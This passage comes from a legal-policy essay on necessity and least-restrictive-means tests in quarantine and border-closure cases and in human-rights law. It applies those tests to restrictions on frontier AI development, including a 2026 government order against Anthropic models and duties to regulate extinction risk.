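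That favours waiting, but the result depends on the assumptions. If most of the other danger falls in the next ten years, a year's delay loses up to 0.6 points, and testing would have to remove a fifth of the danger from AI to make up for that. The delay is also a loss if researchers learn nothing in the extra year, or if a less careful developer uses it to catch up. The calculation leaves out people who die of ordinary diseases during the delay.

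Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule that always favours caution, but there is still a good case for short delays during which researchers can learn something. A halt lasting decades needs better evidence, because people lose more protection with each further year, and a government cannot later make up for the cures they missed.

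## How courts have tested quarantines and border closures

Like health officers, judges who review a quarantine cannot wait for better evidence. They must decide whether the government has shown enough, often while scientists still disagree about the disease. Some courts have demanded firm proof about a single patient, while others have accepted informed guesses about thousands of travellers.

### Plague in Chinatown

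In March 1900, health officials in San Francisco found signs of bubonic plague in a man who had died in Chinatown. After several more deaths, the city sealed off twelve blocks that housed more than 10,000 people. Jew Ho, a grocer who lived inside the cordon, asked a federal court to lift it.

In *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, Jew Ho's side produced doctors who said there was no plague in the city. Judge William Morrow found them persuasive but assumed for the sake of the ruling that the board of health was right. He still ruled against the quarantine because it left everyone inside the cordon free to mix, so plague would spread more easily than if officials had quarantined only the houses where they had found it. Quarantining only those houses was both milder and more effective, and Morrow left the city free to do so.

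Officials had enforced the cordon only against Chinese residents, which Morrow held was a denial of equal protection. The discrimination was also evidence against the quarantine's effectiveness, because if living in those blocks was dangerous, exempting some residents made no medical sense.

Morrow was wrong to doubt that the city had plague. By 1904 about 120 people there had caught it, and nearly all of them had died. But his ruling did not depend on that doubt. Scientists later confirmed that fleas carry plague from rats to people, so a cordon that stopped only people would have done little to contain the disease.

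### Jacobson and the COVID-19 cases

Five years later, the US Supreme Court was much more lenient toward health officials. During a smallpox outbreak, Cambridge, Massachusetts, required adults to get vaccinated or pay a $5 fine. Henning Jacobson refused and wanted to present evidence that vaccination was useless or dangerous. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the court held that elected officials, not judges, should choose between competing medical theories. Judges should intervene only if a measure has no "real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights. Officials did not have to show that nothing milder would work. The Chinatown quarantine would probably have failed even this test, since Morrow thought it increased the danger.

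During the COVID-19 pandemic, the justices disagreed over whether this deference still applied to rights that courts now protect with strict scrutiny. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (May 2020), they voted 5 to 4 not to block California's limits on attendance at worship. Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that officials who act amid medical uncertainty should have especially broad latitude.

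In November 2020, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the US Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to block New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with many infections. The majority applied strict scrutiny because the state had treated worship more harshly than some businesses. It also said the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building, which would have been less restrictive. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the plaintiff in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) could have avoided vaccination by paying a modest fine, so the case was a poor precedent for heavier burdens.

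The court's move to stricter review by November owed at least as much to a change in its membership as to new knowledge about the virus. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and the other eight justices divided as they had in May, although Roberts now objected mainly that New York had already relaxed the limits. Still, officials knew more about the virus by November and had had longer to refine their rules, which is a good reason for stricter review.

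### Confining one patient

Courts are usually strictest when the state wants to confine a particular person. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state commits someone to a mental hospital. This standard is higher than the ordinary civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but lower than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court reasoned that a mistaken commitment harms the patient much more than a mistaken release harms the state. West Virginia's highest court extended the standard to tuberculosis patients in *Greene v. Edwards* (1980).

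*City of Newark v. J.S.* (1993) concerned a homeless man with HIV and active tuberculosis who wanted to leave hospital against medical advice. New Jersey's tuberculosis statute dated from the early twentieth century and contained few safeguards, but the judge interpreted it as requiring notice, a lawyer, a hearing, clear and convincing evidence, and the least restrictive means of protecting the public.

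The city met that standard. Tests showed that J.S. was infectious, and the hospital's records showed that he had ignored its infection-control rules, left the hospital before and failed to finish his treatment. The obvious alternative was isolation at home, but J.S. had no home, so the judge kept him in hospital while he remained infectious. A richer patient with the same disease and record might have been allowed to isolate at home. Whether a milder measure is available can therefore depend on what the patient owns or what the state has chosen to pay for.

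In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed the isolation of Enhorn, who had infected a younger man with HIV before learning that he himself had the virus. In 1994 a medical officer instructed Enhorn to tell sexual partners about the infection, use condoms, limit his drinking and keep his medical appointments. After he missed several appointments, a Swedish court ordered him into hospital. Courts kept renewing the order for almost seven years, but Enhorn repeatedly ran away and spent only about a year and a half confined.

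The European court accepted that HIV was dangerous to public health. But it held that a state may isolate someone only as a last resort, after considering less severe measures and finding them insufficient. The Swedish government could not name any less severe measure it had considered during those seven years. There was also no evidence that Enhorn had infected anyone during that time, including the long periods when he was in hiding. The court's requirement is stricter than the one Childress and colleagues propose, since they would often accept a reasoned, good-faith belief that coercion is necessary.

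Kaci Hickox, an American nurse, returned to the United States in October 2014 after treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. New Jersey held her in a tent for about three days, although she felt well and tested negative. She then went home to Maine, where the state's health commissioner, Mary Mayhew, asked a court to keep her away from public places until 21 days after her last possible exposure. The alternative was to monitor her daily and let her go out.

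In *Mayhew v. Hickox* (2014), Judge Charles LaVerdiere ordered monitoring for Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had treated Ebola patients, instead of the stricter limits on her movement that Maine wanted. She had to let officials check her health, tell them her travel plans and report any symptoms at once. Maine law required clear and convincing evidence that the stricter limits were necessary, and the state did not have it, because people with Ebola do not infect others before they have symptoms. Monitoring would have detected the disease at about the time Hickox became infectious, though she never developed it. LaVerdiere acknowledged that people were afraid but did not treat their fear as evidence that she was infectious.

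Someone with COVID-19 can infect others before feeling ill, so monitoring for symptoms would not have been an equal alternative for travellers in 2020.

### Western Australia's closed border

From 5 April 2020, Western Australia barred everyone from entering unless they belonged to an exempt group, such as freight drivers or certain officials. Clive Palmer, a Queensland businessman with mining interests in the state, applied for an exemption and was refused. He then argued that the closure violated section 92 of the Australian constitution, which requires trade and movement among the states to be "absolutely free".

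Australia's highest court, the High Court, sent the factual questions to Justice Darryl Rangiah of the Federal Court, whose findings appear in *Palmer v State of Western Australia (No 4)* (2020). Five medical experts gave evidence together, so lawyers could put one expert's claims to the others. The state accepted the burden of proof, and Rangiah decided most of the underlying facts on the ordinary civil standard. The parties also agreed that the closure had to be justified under the conditions at the time of the case, regardless of those in April.

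Before the pandemic, about 5,000 people a day arrived from other states. The closure cut this to about 470, and Rangiah found that it reduced the chance of importing the virus roughly in proportion, by 85 to 90 percent.

One alternative was to let people in but screen them, test them twice and make them wear masks. The epidemiologist Tony Blakely modelled the chance of at least one outbreak a month under various rules. The figures below are for travellers from Victoria, which had 4,542 active cases in late July, and New South Wales, which had 160.

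| Rule for arriving travellers | Victoria | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100% | 3.62% |
| Screening, masks on flights and two tests | 99.8% | 1.13% |
| The same, plus masks for 14 days | 75.7% | 0.26% |
| Quarantine for 14 days, with screening and masks on flights | 62.3% | 0.18% |

Blakely warned that the true figures could be up to four times as high, and the model did not account for people who deliberately broke the rules. Rangiah found the model somewhat useful but noted that screening misses people without symptoms, tests miss about 15 percent of infections, and some people will not wear masks. He concluded that these measures would be less effective than the closure.

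That conclusion is hard to dispute for Victoria but less clear for New South Wales. On Blakely's figures, screening, tests and masks together would cut the chance of an outbreak by about 93 percent, which is at least as good as the closure's effect on imported cases. Rangiah compared the measures mainly by how well they kept the virus out, which masks do little to achieve, although they slow its spread afterwards. As with Allen and Selgelid's subgoals, the choice of what to measure affected which alternatives looked equally effective. The closure might still have been the better measure after allowing for people who broke the rules.

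Hotel quarantine for all travellers was the alternative that came closest to matching the border closure. Rangiah found that it would be no riskier than the closure if the state could manage the numbers. The state could not, because it was using six hotels, with 1,697 rooms, and could safely run only one more. Blakely assumed that half the usual number of travellers, about 2,500 a day, would still come. If each stayed a fortnight, the state would have had to house about 35,000 people at once.

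Palmer's side also proposed restricting only people from "hotspots", areas with many cases. Peter Collignon, an infectious-disease specialist, thought that quarantining these people would work at least as well as the closure. Under cross-examination, he accepted that his reasons had been economic and social, although the question was about health. The main difficulty was delay, because infected people typically take five or six days to develop symptoms, and some may leave a hotspot before officials identify it. Collignon agreed that such a delay had helped the virus spread from Melbourne to New South Wales. Travellers could also lie about where they had been. Treating all of Victoria as a hotspot would avoid most of these problems, but for Victorians it would be the same as a closed border.

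Rangiah could not put a reliable number on the chance that infected people would arrive if the border opened. He rated it high for travellers from Victoria, moderate for New South Wales, low for South Australia and very low for Tasmania. He concluded that officials should take a precautionary approach because an uncontrolled outbreak could be catastrophic.

### What the High Court made of the findings

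In the High Court of Australia's *Palmer v Western Australia* (2021), all five judges rejected the challenge to the state's border closure. Chief Justice Susan Kiefel and Justice Patrick Keane held that a law is not reasonably necessary if an effective alternative would restrict freedom less. They asked in turn whether the law was suitable, necessary and proportionate, a test Australian lawyers call structured proportionality. Justice Stephen Gageler rejected that test and asked only whether the law was reasonably necessary. According to *Constitutional Algebra* in Bar News, Justice Rangiah's clear findings probably helped judges who disagreed about the test to agree on the result.

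Palmer's best argument was that the state could safely admit people from places with few or no cases. Rangiah's findings on this point conflict. In one list he accepted the state's allegation that any easing of the border closure while the virus was spreading elsewhere in Australia would increase the risk, but in the next he rejected it because the state might be able to reopen to some places without significantly more risk. Kiefel and Keane held that the findings gave no reason to make the state accept "some undefined level of risk".

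This reasoning makes the necessity test very easy to pass. If the state need not accept any added risk, a milder measure must be almost perfect to count as an equal alternative. The final weighing of benefit against burden then becomes the main protection for people's freedom, and here it was brief. Rangiah had considered only health, at the parties' request, and Palmer gave the High Court no evidence of economic effects to weigh against the health benefits. Kiefel and Keane accepted that the restrictions were severe but held that protecting health and life "amply justifies" them. Neither Rangiah nor the High Court had to decide how much extra safety would justify keeping Tasmanians out.

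The judges focused mostly on the emergency law, because Palmer did not dispute that it authorised the closure. A state of emergency lasted three days unless a minister extended it, for up to 14 days at a time. Before declaring one, the minister had to consider official advice and be satisfied that extraordinary measures were needed. Justice James Edelman acknowledged that the law could have been milder, for example with extensions limited to seven days. But he would strike down a law only if there were "obvious and compelling alternatives" that achieved its purpose to the same extent. Otherwise, he thought, the test would depend on how ingenious the challenger's lawyers were.

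### Newfoundland's travel ban

In May 2020, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador barred most non-residents from entering. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, asked to enter after her mother's death on 5 May. Officials refused but let her in when she asked again eight days later. She and a civil-liberties group argued that the ban violated the right to move freely within Canada.

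Under Canada's *Oakes* test, named after a 1986 case, the government must answer much the same four questions as under other such tests. The necessity step is called "minimal impairment". McCarthy Tétrault's *COVID-19* explains how the trial judge, Justice Burrage, applied the test in 2020. Self-isolation, social distancing and more testing would all have helped, but he found that no combination of them could effectively replace the ban. He deferred to health officials because judges lack their expertise and the margin for error is small when a mistake could kill people.

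In February 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the travel ban in *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador*. The judges disagreed about which clause protects travel between provinces, but all found that the ban infringed the right and that the infringement was justified. According to Torys' *Supreme Court gives guidance on mobility rights and bilingual Charter interpretation* (2026), it mattered that the limits were temporary, that the province's population was unusually vulnerable, and that its health system could treat few patients. The majority wrote that officials had to act swiftly despite "a lack of concrete medical and scientific evidence" (quoted in Bronskill, 2026).

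The burden of proof stayed with the government, but Slaw's *Summaries Sunday* (2026) reports that minimal impairment is "not a standard of perfection" and that courts must not apply it with hindsight. Judges therefore had to ask what officials could reasonably have believed in May 2020, when the virus had been known for about five months.

Taylor's case shows why it matters whether a court tests a rule or one application of it. She had offered to quarantine for 14 days, and the province already admitted some exempt travellers on that condition. Her quarantine would presumably have been as safe as theirs. A stronger defence of the ban is that the province could not supervise every visitor who made the same offer, much as Western Australia could not house every traveller. That defends the general rule but not the initial refusal to admit her. Officials reconsidered and allowed her the milder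 measure of quarantine, but an eight-day delay can mean missing a burial.

### Precaution as a legal argument

The province and its supporters asked the Canadian court to add the precautionary principle to the *Oakes* test. According to BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), the majority declined, reasoning that the existing test was flexible enough because judges already defer to governments on complex policy when the evidence is inconclusive.

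A year earlier, Labelle Eastaugh's *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights* had criticised Canadian judges for using the principle during the pandemic without saying what it meant. In this context, uncertainty means that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm, unlike the odds of a coin toss. Officials facing such uncertainty need some other rule, because ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can show whether a precaution is worthwhile only when the odds are known.

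Labelle Eastaugh uses the legal scholar Richard Stewart's list of four such rules. The weakest only allows the state to regulate despite uncertainty. The second requires the state, if it regulates, to keep a possibly dangerous activity within a margin of safety. The third requires people who carry out such an activity to use the best available technology unless they can show that the activity poses no meaningful risk. The strongest bans the activity unless they can show this.

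Labelle Eastaugh argues that courts should use only the weakest version of the precautionary principle in constitutional cases, and thinks even that would add little because judges already follow it. The stronger versions treat uncertainty as a reason to restrict people, so a government could defend a limit on rights by pointing to gaps in its own evidence.

The Canadian majority's position is close to this. Rangiah went further, reasoning that when the consequences could be catastrophic, all reasonable and effective measures should ideally be in place, at least from a purely public-health perspective. The difference may matter little in practice, since both governments won without estimating the probability of harm, in Canada through deference and in Australia through precaution. But under the Canadian approach, the government must still show that milder measures would have been less effective,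 which should get harder as knowledge improves.

Law360 Canada's *Mobility, emergencies, constitutional limits* raises the concern that emergencies can gradually lead courts to accept a wider range of limits. Neither *Palmer* nor *Taylor* contains a rule about when deference should end.

### Why some courts demand more proof than others

Courts were stricter in the cases about one person partly because better evidence was available. A laboratory could test J.S., and officials could watch Hickox for symptoms. A judge could also design a milder plan for one person. Governments don't have comparable evidence about each of several thousand travellers a day, so they must rely on averages and rules of thumb. As a result, a state may need stronger proof to confine one nurse for three weeks than to close a border to millions of people for months. Physical confinement burdens each person much more,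 which explains part of the difference, but the total burden of a border closure can be far larger.

*Jew Ho* is the exception because the court strictly reviewed a group measure. Judge Morrow could tell, without knowing how dangerous the plague was, that the cordon would work badly and that officials were enforcing it unequally. Judges can often detect both faults without scientific training. Unequal treatment also triggered strict review in the Brooklyn case.

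The state of scientific knowledge can help or hurt a government's case. Maine's case failed because doctors had studied Ebola since 1976 and knew when patients become infectious. In 2020, governments benefited from the lack of such knowledge about COVID-19. This gives governments an incentive not to study their own restrictions, because they can then keep pleading uncertainty. Judges can reduce that incentive by deferring less over time. Newfoundland had weeks to choose a measure, while Sweden had almost seven years to try something milder than isolating Enhorn.

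Short time limits also help a government's case, because they let officials correct a mistake and force the government to defend the measure again at each renewal. But the Swedish courts repeatedly renewed Enhorn's isolation, so a time limit protects people only if the reviewer asks for new evidence.

### The same method applied to an AI restriction

A court could apply much of this method to the US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. It could make the government produce its evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary, and have experts question one another's claims. Several disputed facts were testable: whether the jailbreak worked, what it exposed, and whether rival models could do the same. If they could, an order against one company would look like the Chinatown cordon, which treated people differently although they posed the same danger. The court could also ask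 why officials had not started by limiting access to vetted organisations.

Getting a ruling in time would be harder, since the withdrawal lasted only 18 days. The court in Maine ruled on Hickox's case within days, but it had only one question to decide and the science was well established. Palmer sued in May 2020 and lost in November, and Taylor waited almost six years. An AI order that lasts a few weeks might therefore get either a quick hearing on narrow facts or a full review long after it has ended.

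Licensing or a limit on computation would resemble the border closures more closely. Judges could compare such a rule with named alternatives and check whether the government had tested those alternatives. They could also ask whether a milder option was unavailable only because the state had not paid for it. Western Australia had too few quarantine hotels, and a government with too few qualified testers might similarly claim that it had to ban large training runs. Judges could also require expiry dates and new evidence at each renewal.

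A judge reviewing restrictions on AI could not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Justice Rangiah could not quantify a risk that was much easier to estimate, although he had case counts for each state, the number of daily arrivals and the time infected people take to develop symptoms. He could still rank the measures because everyone understood how the virus spread. Experts on AI disagree about how a loss of control would happen, so a judge would have a weaker basis for ranking outside testing against a limit on computation.

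If a court also followed *Palmer* and did not require the government to accept any added risk, almost any AI restriction would pass the necessity test. A court could avoid this by making the government state the level of risk it was aiming for, then asking whether a less restrictive rule would also achieve it. This would stop officials from changing the target whenever someone proposed an alternative, though how much risk is acceptable would remain a political choice.

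In the United States, courts might scrutinize restrictions on an AI developer even less closely than this. They would probably apply a lenient test similar to *Jacobson*'s unless they treated training a model as a fundamental liberty or a law such as Montana's required strict review.

All of these lawsuits tested what the state did to people who might spread disease. The officials who granted exemptions, rather than the courts, directly asked whether the travellers' reasons justified the risk to everyone else. They admitted freight drivers and people visiting dying relatives, and turned away tourists. A licensing office could question developers in the same way, asking what a training run was for and whether a safer system would do. A developer that disagreed could then challenge a refusal in court.

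## Human-rights limits on states and duties to protect life

Swedish courts kept renewing Enhorn's isolation, and he won only when he took his case to an international court. International human-rights law limits what a state may do to people even when its own judges approve. It also requires states to protect people's lives, so a government that ignored a deadly epidemic could also violate it. Applied to AI, these rules would protect developers and users from needless restrictions and require states to protect everyone from dangerous systems.

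### The Siracusa Principles

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is the main UN treaty on freedoms such as movement, speech and assembly. Several of its articles let states limit these freedoms when that is "necessary" for public health or another listed purpose, but the treaty does not define the word. In 1984, legal experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out what it should mean. The United Nations published their conclusions as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985).

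The principles are guidance, and no state has ratified them. They reached the UN as an attachment to a Dutch diplomatic letter, *Note verbale dated 84/08/24 from the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands* (United Nations, 1984). Their authority comes from the treaty they interpret, which binds its members.

Under principle 10, a limitation is necessary only if it rests on a ground the treaty allows, responds to a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. Principle 11 requires the state to use "no more restrictive means than are required" to achieve the limitation's purpose. The state bears the burden of justifying the limitation (principle 12), and people must be able to challenge abusive uses of it and obtain a remedy (principle 8).

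Under principle 10, whether a measure is "necessary" depends on the importance of its aim and whether it does more good than harm, while principle 11 requires the state to use the mildest measure that would work. Allen and Selgelid point out that neither principle implies the other. A month-long curfew might meet a pressing need and do more good than harm, yet violate principle 11 because two weeks would have been enough. The mildest way to pursue a trivial aim would satisfy principle 11 but not principle 10.

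States may limit rights on public-health grounds only to deal with a serious threat to the health of the population or of individuals within it. The measures must specifically aim to prevent disease or injury, or to care for the sick and injured. A government could not cite an epidemic to ban a protest that posed no risk of infection.

### Limiting a right and suspending it

A state that limits a right stays within the terms of the treaty. The article on freedom of movement, for example, already allows public-health restrictions. In an emergency, a state may also derogate, which means temporarily suspending some of its obligations.

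Derogation has stricter conditions. An actual or imminent danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety or the basic functioning of the state. The government must proclaim the emergency, immediately notify the other parties to the treaty and give its reasons. The legislature must review the measures periodically, and courts need not accept the government's view that the measures are necessary. Some rights remain in force throughout, including the right to life and freedom from torture.

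A state may not derogate from rights, meaning suspend them, if ordinary limitations would be adequate, or merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger". Those rules would prevent a government from suspending rights today because AI might one day escape human control. It could still require licences for training runs as an ordinary limitation, if it could justify them. A halt lasting decades would be especially hard to defend as a derogation, which must end as soon as the emergency allows.

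### Rules added since 1984

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed gaps in the Siracusa Principles. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights* describes them as too narrow and unspecific, with too little accountability. They cover only civil and political rights, although lockdowns also deprived people of food and medical care. To address these gaps, more than 150 people helped draft the International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2023). Experts wrote this document too, and they chose a "progressive interpretation" of existing law, so governments may dispute parts of it.

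The 2023 text requires states to keep reviewing their measures and to lift any that the evidence no longer supports, including when a less restrictive alternative emerges. A quarantine justified in March might have to end in June if a rapid test had become available.

States may also take precautions when the evidence is inconclusive and an emergency could seriously harm people's lives or health. Even then, they must choose the least restrictive precaution that gives an appropriate level of protection, publish their medical reasons and involve the public in judging how serious the risk is. In Western Australia's border case, by contrast, judges rejected the milder measures partly because of uncertainty.

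Unlike either expert text, the International Health Regulations are binding. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), Article 43 bars health measures that restrict international traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the same level of health protection. If a measure significantly interferes with that traffic, the government must inform the WHO within 48 hours and provide its scientific reasons.

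The words "reasonably available" matter because a state may be unable to carry out an alternative that would work in theory. Western Australia, for example, could not quarantine every traveller in a hotel.

Enforcement is weak because the WHO cannot compel governments to act. Amendments adopted in 2024 created a new category of "pandemic emergency", but the United States rejected them in July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). The Ugandan newspaper New Vision reported that 11 of the 196 member states had rejected them and that earlier versions of the regulations would still apply to those states.

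During the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, a similar 48-hour rule for AI would have required the US government to give its reasons to an international body that weekend. The government never published those reasons.

### The duty to protect life

The ICCPR also protects the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained this duty in *General comment No. 36* (2018). States must exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private people and companies. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies.

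The duty extends to companies' activities at home that directly and reasonably foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad. The Committee lists industrial accidents and diseases such as malaria among the dangers that may call for action. It also recommends contingency plans for disasters, including radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks. But states need only take measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them.

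General comments are influential interpretations, but they are not binding. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified the ICCPR and China has only signed it, so the treaty does not fully bind both.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people, nine of them relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew or should have known that lives were at risk and did not act. It noted that a gas-extraction system could have helped without excessive expense. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) explains that the European cases require states to regulate dangerous activities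 at every stage, from licensing to supervision.

Courts have since applied related duties to climate change. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, the same European court ruled that Switzerland's climate rules were inadequate, partly because the country had not set a quantified limit on its emissions. The court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life, but did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. In an advisory opinion the same year, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must act against marine pollution from greenhouse gases without waiting for scientific certainty.

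Two more advisory opinions followed in July 2025. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights called for a heightened standard of diligence on climate change. The International Court of Justice held that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private emitters. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but courts give them considerable weight in later cases.

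### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the chance is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.
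3. This principle belongs to general international law. It covers dangerous technologies as well as damage to the environment, and it requires states to act instead of merely allowing them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to address foreseeable threats, including distant ones and those from private companies. Human-rights bodies increasingly interpret this duty in a precautionary way.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without proof that the risk is real.

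They do not propose a particular form of regulation. Their conclusion rules out ignoring the danger but does not favour a ban over a licence.

### Whether the danger is foreseeable

Some catastrophic harms from AI are clearly foreseeable. Several developers added safeguards against biological-weapons misuse to their models in 2025, and New York and California have passed laws on catastrophic risk. A government can hardly claim that a danger was unforeseeable if its own legislators have described it.

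Extinction through loss of control is harder to classify. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war, but they also place AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. The climate rulings, by contrast, relied on decades of measurements and a broad scientific consensus.

Their precedents are also less favourable than they suggest. They cite *Öneryıldız* among cases about dangers that had not yet materialised, but 39 people had died before the court ruled. Turkish officials had received a specific written warning, so the case supports a duty to act on expert warnings more strongly than a duty to act when experts disagree.

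In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered threats to Torres Strait Islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. This supports the view that a threat need not be imminent. But while the Committee found violations of other rights, it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on AI. Scher and colleagues would answer that this time may run out without warning.

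### Whether the state's failure would cause the harm

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Switzerland's argument that its own measures would make little difference because its share of global emissions was small. The court held that reasonable measures need only have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. A state might also make a comparable argument about AI rules, because if it stops a training run, a company elsewhere may carry out a similar one.

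The United States would probably meet that standard for AI, because several of the leading developers are based there and American rules would at least slow them down. A country with no frontier developers could do much less alone. Its duty might consist mainly of preparing for accidents and cooperating with other states, which Druzin and colleagues also derive from the precautionary principle.

Finding a claimant is also difficult. Nobody would be left to sue after extinction, so a court would have to hear the case while the danger was still hypothetical. The general comment allows this, since a violation does not require a death. But courts usually want claimants who are more affected than the general public, and an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone. In the Swiss climate case, the European court refused to hear the individual women's complaints and accepted only their association's.

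### The status of precaution

The claim that precaution is a binding principle of general international law is the weakest part of the argument. In 2011, the Law of the Sea tribunal's seabed chamber identified only "a trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. World Trade Organization (WTO) judges held in 1998 that the principle had not yet been authoritatively formulated outside environmental law, and a WTO panel said in 2006 that the legal debate was unresolved. Druzin and colleagues report these rulings, mostly in their footnotes. The more recent climate opinions still concern the environment.

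The human-rights texts do not establish a general duty to take precautions. The UN Human Rights Committee advises states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", but only in a paragraph about the environment. Under the 2023 principles on health emergencies, states "may" take precautions but are not required to.

Druzin and colleagues would go further and require developers to prove their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar reading of one treaty in 2010, in Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills.

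Their conclusion may not need the disputed principle of precaution. If an AI catastrophe is reasonably foreseeable, the ordinary duty of due diligence already applies, and a state that refuses even to investigate the danger probably violates it. But this argument supports a more modest duty for governments to assess the risk and take reasonable steps, which might at first mean only compulsory testing and incident reporting.

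Even the precautionary principle favours economical measures. The version that states adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 refers to "cost-effective measures". Opponents of AI regulation often cite Sunstein's criticism of precaution, but he accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He would still have regulators choose the least costly means to their ends, which resembles a necessity test.

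### Threats from private companies

Human-rights treaties bind states, but most frontier AI developers are private companies. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business, companies should respect human rights, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that these principles create no legal obligation. The International Commission of Jurists describes a "duty" on businesses, but in an expert text that is also not binding. International law therefore applies to developers mainly through the state's duty to regulate them.

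A state that builds dangerous AI itself has a more direct obligation not to take life arbitrarily. The Human Rights Committee treats a killing as arbitrary if, among other things, it was unnecessary because less harmful means were available. Druzin and colleagues infer that no benefit could justify an AI project that ended in extinction. That is true of extinction itself, but a government has to decide in advance, when it faces only a chance of disaster.

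The Committee comes closest to regulating AI development in its comments on autonomous weapons. It holds that states should not develop and operate weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless their use has been shown to comply with the right to life. The Committee has not extended this requirement of prior proof to civilian AI.

### A floor and a ceiling

The duty to protect life sets the least a state must do about a danger, and the limits on restricting rights set the most it may do. In the earlier illustration, AI adds 3 percentage points of danger if developers run their usual tests, 1 point under a licence with outside testing, and half a point if the state bans large training runs. Suppose due diligence requires the state to bring the added danger down to 1 point. Leaving developers to their usual tests would then breach the duty. If the government also aims for 1 point,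 a ban would breach the limits, because the licence achieves that aim with less restriction.

But a government may aim higher than the law requires. If it sets a target of half a point, the licence is no longer an equal alternative, so the ban passes the necessity test. Proportionality then becomes the main limit, as in the Western Australian case.

The necessity test cannot by itself leave a state with no lawful way to meet its duty to protect life. Among the measures that would reduce the danger enough, at least one has no alternative that is less restrictive, and that measure passes the test. The proportionality test might still exclude it if it burdened other people's rights too heavily. But the duty to protect life requires only reasonable measures, so a court would be more likely to conclude that the state had no duty to take that measure than that it had no lawful option.

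The right to life supports safe access to useful AI as well as control of dangerous AI. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. A government that banned a system capable of stopping malaria deaths might have to explain why it could not prevent those deaths in a safer way.

### Which rights an AI restriction would engage

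Quarantine restricts freedom of movement and sometimes physical liberty, but requiring a licence for training runs restricts neither. A developer refused a licence would mainly complain about lost property and business. The ICCPR does not protect property, and companies cannot bring complaints under it in their own name. The European human-rights system does protect companies' property, but gives states wide discretion to control its use.

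Withdrawing a model that is already in use affects more people. The ICCPR protects the freedom to seek and receive information, and someone who loses access to a chatbot could argue that the state has restricted that freedom. Courts have not settled how far it covers AI. The order against Anthropic also singled out foreign nationals, which raises a question of discrimination. The Siracusa Principles require clear and accessible rules, and an unpublished order is hard to reconcile with that requirement. But when the United States ratified the ICCPR, it declared that people could not enforce the treaty directly in American courts.

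The international halt that Scher and colleagues propose would go further. Inspecting computers in people's homes would interfere with privacy. Banning research into more capable AI would restrict scientific freedom, a right under a separate UN treaty on economic, social and cultural rights. Banning publication of the results would restrict expression.

A government could cite public health to defend restrictions on expression meant to stop people from using AI to start an epidemic. To defend restrictions meant to prevent loss of control of AI, it would have to cite public order, national security or the rights of others. Under principle 36, when a right in the ICCPR conflicts with one outside it, decision-makers should recognise that the treaty protects the most fundamental rights. This favours the public's right to life over a developer's right to property, which the treaty does not include.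 The principle is less useful for defending a ban on publishing research, because the treaty also protects freedom of expression.

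## The duty to minimize risk in research ethics

Whereas human-rights law applies to private developers mainly through the state, research ethics applies directly to the people who create a risk, and does so before anyone is harmed. For example, a doctor who wants to test a new drug must first persuade a committee that the study exposes its volunteers to no more risk than necessary.

The researcher is a closer model for a frontier developer than the health officer is. Researchers and developers both expose some people to risk partly for the good of others, and they stand to gain money or reputation if the project succeeds. They also usually know more about the dangers than the people who face them. The most important difference is that research volunteers have agreed to take part.

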